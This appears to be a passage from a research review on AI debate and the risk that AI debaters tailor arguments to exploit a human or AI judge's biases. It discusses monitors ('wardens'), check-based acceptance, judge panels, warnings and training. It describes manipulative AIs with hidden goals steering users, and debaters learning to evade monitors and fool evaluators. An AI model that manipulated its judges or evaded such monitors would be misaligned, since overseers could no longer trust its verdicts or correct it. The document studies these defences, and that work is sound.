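The proofs have no term for how well an argument suits the judge. The following model adds one. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, but it helps to separate the part of tailoring that two debaters can cancel out from the part that they can't. Let *p* be the probability that the judge reaches the correct verdict. Then

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *E* + *F*

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct verdict, which is zero when *p* is 50%. *E* is the evidence advantage of the true side. *F* is how much better the true side's case fits the judge's beliefs than the false side's, so it is negative when the false side's case fits better. The formula resembles Bayes' rule, under which an ideal judge adds the weight of the evidence to the log-odds of the prior belief. But *F* also covers things an ideal judge would ignore, such as whether the wording sounds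 like the judge's own side.

| Situation | *E* | *F* | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false case fits the judge much better | 1.0 | −1.5 | 38% |
| The true side matches the fit completely | 1.0 | 0 | 73% |
| The true side matches the presentation but not the content | 1.0 | −0.9 | 52% |

In the top row, the true side has the better evidence but loses most of the time. The hope is that tailoring by both sides cancels out. If tailoring affected only presentation, an equally skilled opponent could bring *F* back to zero, and the judge would be right 73% of the time.

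The bottom row shows the result if −0.6 of the original −1.5 came from presentation and −0.9 from content, meaning what each side asks the judge to believe. Both debaters can use the juror's vocabulary and appeal to property rights, but the family's advocate also has to ask her to trust a government laboratory, and the plant's advocate doesn't. Rewording the arguments can't remove that difference, and the judge does little better than chance.

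To get back to 73% by other means, the true side would need to raise *E* from 1.0 to 1.9. Quotations the judge can verify may do this, as they did in the experiments with hidden stories. The model is probably too optimistic here, because it treats evidence and fit as separate. If the juror discounts any document with a government stamp, a poor fit also weakens the evidence, and more documents of the same kind won't help much.

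### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

A protocol could allow for systematic errors even if its developers don't know where they are. Suppose the developers assume that people answer at most a small share *ε* of questions wrongly. They could then let Bob replace the human answer with his own on up to that share of questions. Alice can no longer rely on an argument that fails if a few human answers are wrong. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, she can win exactly when some argument for her claim would hold no matter which share *ε* of the human answers were wrong.

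This rewards robust arguments. If the family's whole case depends on one government laboratory, Bob can overrule the judge's opinion that the laboratory is reliable, and the case fails. If a university and a private firm also found the solvent, he would have to overrule the judge on all three.

It is much less clear which set of questions *ε* should be a share of. One option is the questions people ordinarily meet, where developers might have some idea of how often people are wrong. But trained debaters could give the judge very odd questions that people rarely meet and nearly always get wrong. The other option is the questions that come up in debates. Developers can record those, but they have less reason to assume that people answer them well.

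Calculating the allowance over all ordinary questions also gives Bob too much power. Questions about one family's well are a tiny fraction of what people could be asked to judge. Even a 1% allowance would let Bob overrule every human answer related to the well, and Alice could then win only if she needed no human judgment about it.

Choosing *ε* is also hard because the method is meant for questions without an answer key. Developers could estimate it by giving teams of experts plenty of time to answer a sample of the questions, then measuring how often ordinary judges disagree with them. They could also raise *ε* until the system stops doing useful work and then lower it a little, but that would base *ε* on how much error the system can tolerate while staying useful, rather than on how often people are wrong.

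This approach seems particularly unsuited to political bias. Distrust of government affects the answer to every question that involves an official source, so the allowance would have to be large, and few honest arguments on such subjects would survive it. A developer who already knows about the bias is better off dealing with it directly, for example by choosing judges with it in mind.

### Can human judgment bear the weight?

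AISI has tried to write down, as a safety case, everything that would have to be true for developers to rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, in which a top claim rests on subclaims and each subclaim rests on evidence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which Hilton and colleagues summarised for a wider audience, holds that debate would give a system the right goals to learn from if developers also had guarantees that training had explored the possible strategies well enough, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input.

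The whole argument therefore depends on human input as well as on solving the technical problems. Neither progress on obfuscated arguments nor good behavior by the debaters in other respects can make up for a biased judge. The sketch concludes that its argument "is not strong with current techniques". According to Holland and colleagues, even a debate that ends in a correct verdict may still be harmful, because a debater can choose, from the arguments that would win, those that also influence the judge about something else.

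Irving, who worked on most of these protocols, defended the approach in a 90-minute debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky was one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that he began by saying he expects superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

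Yudkowsky has argued since at least 2022 that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns faithfully from their ratings will learn the errors as well. Applied to debate, this is an objection to using human judgment as the oracle. A proof that debate reproduces human judgment gives little assurance if that judgment is wrong in ways a capable system can identify. The system will also have seen far more verdicts than any researcher trying to list the judge's biases, and would probably find the exploitable ones sooner.

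The best reply on Irving's side is that debate requires very little of human judges at any one time. They have to be reliable on the small questions that a debate ends with, but they can be biased elsewhere and don't have to understand the whole problem. Developers can study those small questions, test people on them and prefer arguments that don't depend on a single answer. Irving considers most of the follow-up studies too small or otherwise too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and he hopes for more experiments with human participants and for datasets that test for the problem directly.

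How much this reply achieves depends on the kind of claim a question comes down to. When a dispute about code or accounts comes down to whether a line does what its author says, people of any politics can check it, and tests would reveal any remaining bias. The dispute about the well may come down to whether the laboratory is honest. The juror would then still decide based on distrust, even though the debaters had narrowed the question.

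## What protects a judge from arguments made to fit them?

The safeguard with the best direct evidence is an independent adviser. In an experiment with 120 people, a second AI that watched the conversation and privately warned the user cut a manipulative AI's success rate by more than half. Other safeguards limit what can count toward the verdict, add judges, hide the judge's views from the debaters, or make the judge harder to mislead. Most of them also make honest arguments less effective. The evidence comes mainly from chatbot conversations and advertising, so it's uncertain how well any of these safeguards would protect a person judging a debate.

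### A second model that watches

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) call the adviser a warden. It reads the whole conversation between the user and the first AI. After each of the AI's messages, the warden either stays silent or sends the user a short private note explaining what looks manipulative and suggesting a response. It can't block or edit anything, so the user still makes the decision.

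Each participant made four decisions with an AI's help. In two of them, the AI had a hidden goal of steering the participant to a worse option. It succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one.

| Decision | What the manipulative AI wanted | Fall in its success rate with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of three funds | A worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points |
| Giving a coding assistant access to files | Access to the user's whole home directory | 39 points |
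| Choosing a plan to pitch to a board | The bolder plan, which would probably pay less | 38 points |
| Hiring one of two candidates | The weaker candidate | 19 points (not significant) |

The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the Gemini 3 Flash it was watching.

When the first AI was honest, participants made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden than without one. In the hiring task, the warden too often treated ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it encouraged some people who were already worried about the worst case to be too cautious.

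Whether this cost is worth paying depends on how common manipulation is. Let *m* be the share of conversations in which the AI is manipulative. If all wrong decisions are equally bad, a warden does more good than harm when

35.0 × *m* > 8.6 × (1 − *m*)

which means when *m* is above about 20%. A user of an ordinary chatbot may well be below that level. A debate in which one side must defend a wrong answer always contains someone with a reason to mislead, so a warden looks more worthwhile there.

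The researchers also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in 14 scenarios, with language models in place of people. Wardens reduced the manipulative AI's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, but also reduced the honest AI's by 14.8 points. By the same arithmetic, *m* would have to be above 40%. A warden no more capable than the model it protected still cut the manipulator's success rate to 13.5%, compared with 10.8% for a warden as capable as the manipulator. This result is encouraging for scalable oversight, although the simulated targets followed the warden's advice far more closely than people did.

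The explanation in the note seems to matter. In a smaller set of simulations, the manipulative AI's success rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden could explain its suspicions than when it could only send a risk alert. Nobody has repeated this comparison with people.

The study can't show whether wardens protect people from tailoring in particular, because there was no detectable tailoring effect for them to remove. In one of each participant's two manipulative conversations, the AI had the participant's personality scores and answers to questions about chatbots, programming and investing. This profile made no significant difference in any task, but the estimates ranged from 18.8 points worse to 20.1 points better, so the experiment was too small to settle whether it helps. The profile didn't help in the much larger simulations either.

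In a debate, the opponent already does much of the warden's job. But like the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained, the opponent also gains from false accusations. A warden has no side, so it isn't rewarded for making them. It may still have political leanings, and Wachowiak and colleagues warn that it could be more suspicious of some value systems than of others.

A more serious problem is that the manipulative AI had never trained against a warden. The warden's instructions were to look for appeals to guilt, false urgency, escalating pressure and suspicious claims. Debate training would reward a debater for finding whatever the warden misses, and a set of true facts chosen to suit the juror contains none of these signs.

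### Counting only passed checks

A stricter approach is to give the judge's impression of the argument no weight at all. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person accepts an AI's claim only after it has passed enough checks. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI says in its defence. The procedure is as follows:

1. The person decides on *δ*, the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, such as 5%.
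2. Before each check, they work out *q*, the highest probability that a false claim would pass it. This has to allow for their own mistakes in carrying out the check.
3. If the claim fails a check, they reject it.
4. If it passes, they multiply an evidence score, which starts at 1, by 1 ÷ *q*.
5. They accept the claim when the score reaches 1 ÷ *δ*, which is 20 for a *δ* of 5%. If they run out of time first, they reject it.

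This keeps the chance of accepting a false claim at or below *δ*, however the AI adapts. When the claim is false, the score is multiplied by 1 ÷ *q* with probability at most *q* and otherwise drops to zero, so on average it doesn't grow. Since it also starts at 1, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20.

The method works well for some mathematical claims. A standard random test catches a wrong answer to a matrix multiplication at least half the time, so a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 (3.1%) chance of passing five tests. Allowing for an assumed rate of human slips raises that limit to 3.3%. The limit is 6.2% for a person who does the whole multiplication by hand, because a long calculation has more opportunities for error.

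Random checks save effort only when a false claim has to be wrong in many places, so they work much less well when a single hidden flaw makes the claim false. Suppose an AI says that a conference schedule has no clashes, which depends on 100 separate requirements. If there is only one clash, a randomly chosen requirement has a 1 in 100 chance of exposing it. If the organiser carries out 90% of the checks correctly, the schedule has to pass more than 300 random checks to bring *δ* down to 5%. With that many checks, the proof can no longer guarantee that a good schedule would be accepted, because the organiser's mistakes could cause it to be rejected. Checking every requirement twice would take only 200 checks and would miss a lone clash about 1% of the time, if the mistakes are independent.

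The method is attractive for a judge with political loyalties because a flattering remark adds nothing to the score. The verified quotes in the experiments of Khan and colleagues served a similar purpose. But a person still carries out the checks, and the limit on that person's errors has to hold even if the AI presents accurate material confusingly. The method also excludes contested judgments, and checking a claim against a source doesn't show that the source is right. The juror in the courtroom example could confirm what page 212 of the laboratory's report says, but she has no random test for whether the laboratory is honest.

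No human has yet tried the procedure. In simulations, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 freely, without the prescribed checks. On a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted, without a revision, 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On the harder questions of a test called Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Open-ended questioning seems to stop helping once the questions are too hard for the judge.

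Letting a debater, Bob, overrule a small share of the judge's answers is difficult in practice because he would have to commit in advance to a list of questions far too long to write down. UK AISI suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it, one question at a time, whether to overrule the judge. Developers could test the copy on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't overrule the judge too often. But the copy would need to have thought out a great deal beforehand, which could be very hard.

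### Adding judges with different leanings

If three judges vote independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If each judge independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of seven is right 71% of the time. If each judge's chance is 40%, these figures fall to 35% and 29%, so adding judges helps only if they don't share the leaning that a debater is exploiting.

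Choosing judges with different leanings can help even if no individual judge is any better. Suppose that judges come from two political camps, and that each judge is right 80% of the time when the truth suits their camp and 40% when it doesn't. These are the results for different panels:

| Panel | Truth suits the larger camp | Truth suits the other camp | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 40% | 60% |
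| Three judges from one camp | 90% | 35% | 62% |
| Two from one camp and one from the other | 77% | 54% | 66% |

Mixing the camps raises the average only a little. The main benefit is that the verdict depends much less on whose views the truth fits, since the gap between the two kinds of question falls from 55 points to 22. A debater therefore gains less by appealing to one camp. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the human panels' verdicts also depended heavily on what most members already believed.

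These figures assume that the judges' mistakes are otherwise independent. Both camps may share other weaknesses, such as a preference for confident writing, and a debater trained on a panel's verdicts would learn to exploit those instead. Developers also have to know which leanings to balance. Political leanings are an obvious choice for a question about pollution, but it's much harder to tell which leanings matter for a question about computer code.

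### Hiding the judge from the debaters

A debater can't tailor an argument to a judge without information about them, and a wrong guess about the judge can backfire. In the protocol of Michael and colleagues, judges share their opening probabilities and thoughts with the debaters. Developers could therefore keep these private.

The judge can still reveal her views by asking questions during the debate. If the juror asks who pays the laboratory, both advocates learn that she doubts its independence. If she asks what a property owner is entitled to, they learn which principle she cares about. A protocol could forbid questions, or have someone reword them neutrally before passing them on. Forbidding them may do little harm to accuracy, since questions from human judges didn't improve it in experiments by Khan and colleagues.

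A debater can also learn about its judges through training, which is harder to prevent. Hiding the judges' profiles stops it from adapting to differences between them, but over thousands of verdicts it can still learn the opinions that most of them share. Changing the judges regularly wouldn't solve this if the new ones came from the same population.

Secrecy also has a price, because honest debaters may then spend their few words on points that the judge already accepts.

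For now, hiding the judge's profile from debaters probably makes little difference, since personal information added little to persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. But hiding it takes little effort, and it might matter more once debaters have trained on what persuades particular kinds of people.

### Warning the judge

Warnings take even less effort, and the evidence on them is mixed. The strongest positive result comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, a chatbot tried to change participants' views on political issues. Some participants first read a short paragraph explaining that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may then present information selectively.

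The warning cut the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%) without significantly reducing their trust in AI in general. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this had no detectable further effect. The warning reduced attitude change by only about 2 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and 3 in the second.

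This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, where a warning did not detectably change the effect of conversations about conspiracy theories. The experiment was too small to reliably detect a halving of that effect, but the reduction it measured was much smaller than half. So warnings may also do less when the conversation is about facts, a possibility Orchinik and Rand raise.

Warning people that a message is tailored to them protects them only slightly. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed British political advertisements to 1,767 people across three studies. Advertisements that matched a participant's personality scored 0.15 to 0.22 points higher for persuasiveness on a 5-point scale than those that didn't. A pop-up warning that an advertisement seemed to be written to appeal to the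 participant lowered its score by only 0.03 to 0.06 points.

Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning pop-up had no meaningful effect, but their threshold for a meaningful effect was 0.126 points, more than half of the advantage they were trying to remove. The results are consistent with the pop-up removing between a tenth and a third of that advantage, and they show more clearly that most of it remained. People may even have read the warning as confirmation that the advertisement suited them.

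Other kinds of transparency have similar limits. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages moved people's views by 9.7 points on average, and labeling them as AI-written didn't significantly change this. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021), people who filled in a short questionnaire about their own personality were then up to 26 percentage points better at identifying the advertisements aimed at them, but the study didn't measure whether those advertisements persuaded them less.

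A warning that reduces all persuasion could make a debate judge less accurate, because a judge who is less affected by every argument stays closer to their prior beliefs. In the small numerical model of tailoring, the judge was right 38% of the time when the false case was a much better fit. If a warning halves the effect of the evidence and leaves the judge's prior beliefs unchanged, accuracy falls to 27%. If it halves only the effect of the poor fit, accuracy rises to 56%. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether their warning also weakens accurate or beneficial persuasion, so their results can't show which of these is closer to the truth.

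### Teaching AI judges when to give way

Developers can retrain an AI judge but not a human one, and some retraining is clearly necessary. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive phrases to solutions of mathematics problems, where wording should not affect the score. Even GPT-4o, the most robust model, gave scores up to 4.2% higher, and prompts designed to protect the judges removed only part of the bias.

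One remedy is to train the judge to resist persuasion, but this can also make it reject valid corrections. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had pairs of models discuss trivia questions and recorded many ways each discussion could continue. They scored each reply by how many correct answers followed from it. The better reply sometimes rejected a wrong suggestion and sometimes accepted a correction. Their balanced training used equal numbers of both kinds of example.

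| Version of Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | Adopted misinformation | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | 73% → 40% |
| Trained only to accept persuasion | 86% | 65% → 56% |
| Trained only to resist it | 15% | 44% → 43% |
| Balanced training | 23% | 73% → 73% |

The model trained only to resist persuasion was the hardest to misinform but much less accurate to begin with, though its results varied greatly between training runs. On a test with equal amounts of good and bad persuasion, balanced training raised the average accuracy of three models from 49% to 64%.

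*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar approach to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's accuracy on safety questions under misleading persuasion rose from 4% to 77%, and it became more receptive to corrections.

These are large gains, but both groups worked with questions whose answers they knew. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that their trained models decided whether to switch answers based on which one seemed more plausible to them. This is sensible in trivia, where the model often has some knowledge of the right answer. When the judge knows less than the debaters, or has a political leaning, what seems plausible may just reflect its prior belief. Balanced training could then produce a judge that is persuaded mainly by arguments that fit what it already believes.

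Developers can also tell the debaters to use only accurate arguments, though such instructions may lose their effect during training.

### What developers' safety frameworks cover

Large AI developers publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the list to three and left out persuasion. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigns or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

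The subject returned as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a Californian law on advanced models. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and gives election interference and influence operations as examples. It describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

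Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, the level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The April 2026 version added lower warning levels for some other risks, but not for this one. In a March 2026 post, Google DeepMind (2026) called the manipulation level exploratory. It also described experiments that compare the attitudes and behaviour of people an AI has tried to steer with those of people who had no AI. The company measures how well manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it.

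On persuasion, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are mainly concerned with people who use a released model to manipulate the public. But a debater that learns to exploit its judge's political views does so during training, before anyone outside the company can use it. OpenAI's monitoring after release would come too late to protect that judge, and Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, not for internal use or further development.

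Manipulating a judge fits better under the frameworks' provisions on loss of control and misalignment. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control include models that can evade detection across various evaluation methods, and its framework sometimes covers internal use when a model might get around oversight. But the examples in those tiers are hidden software flaws and gaps in monitoring systems, and none describes a model that gets past its evaluators by telling them what they already believe.
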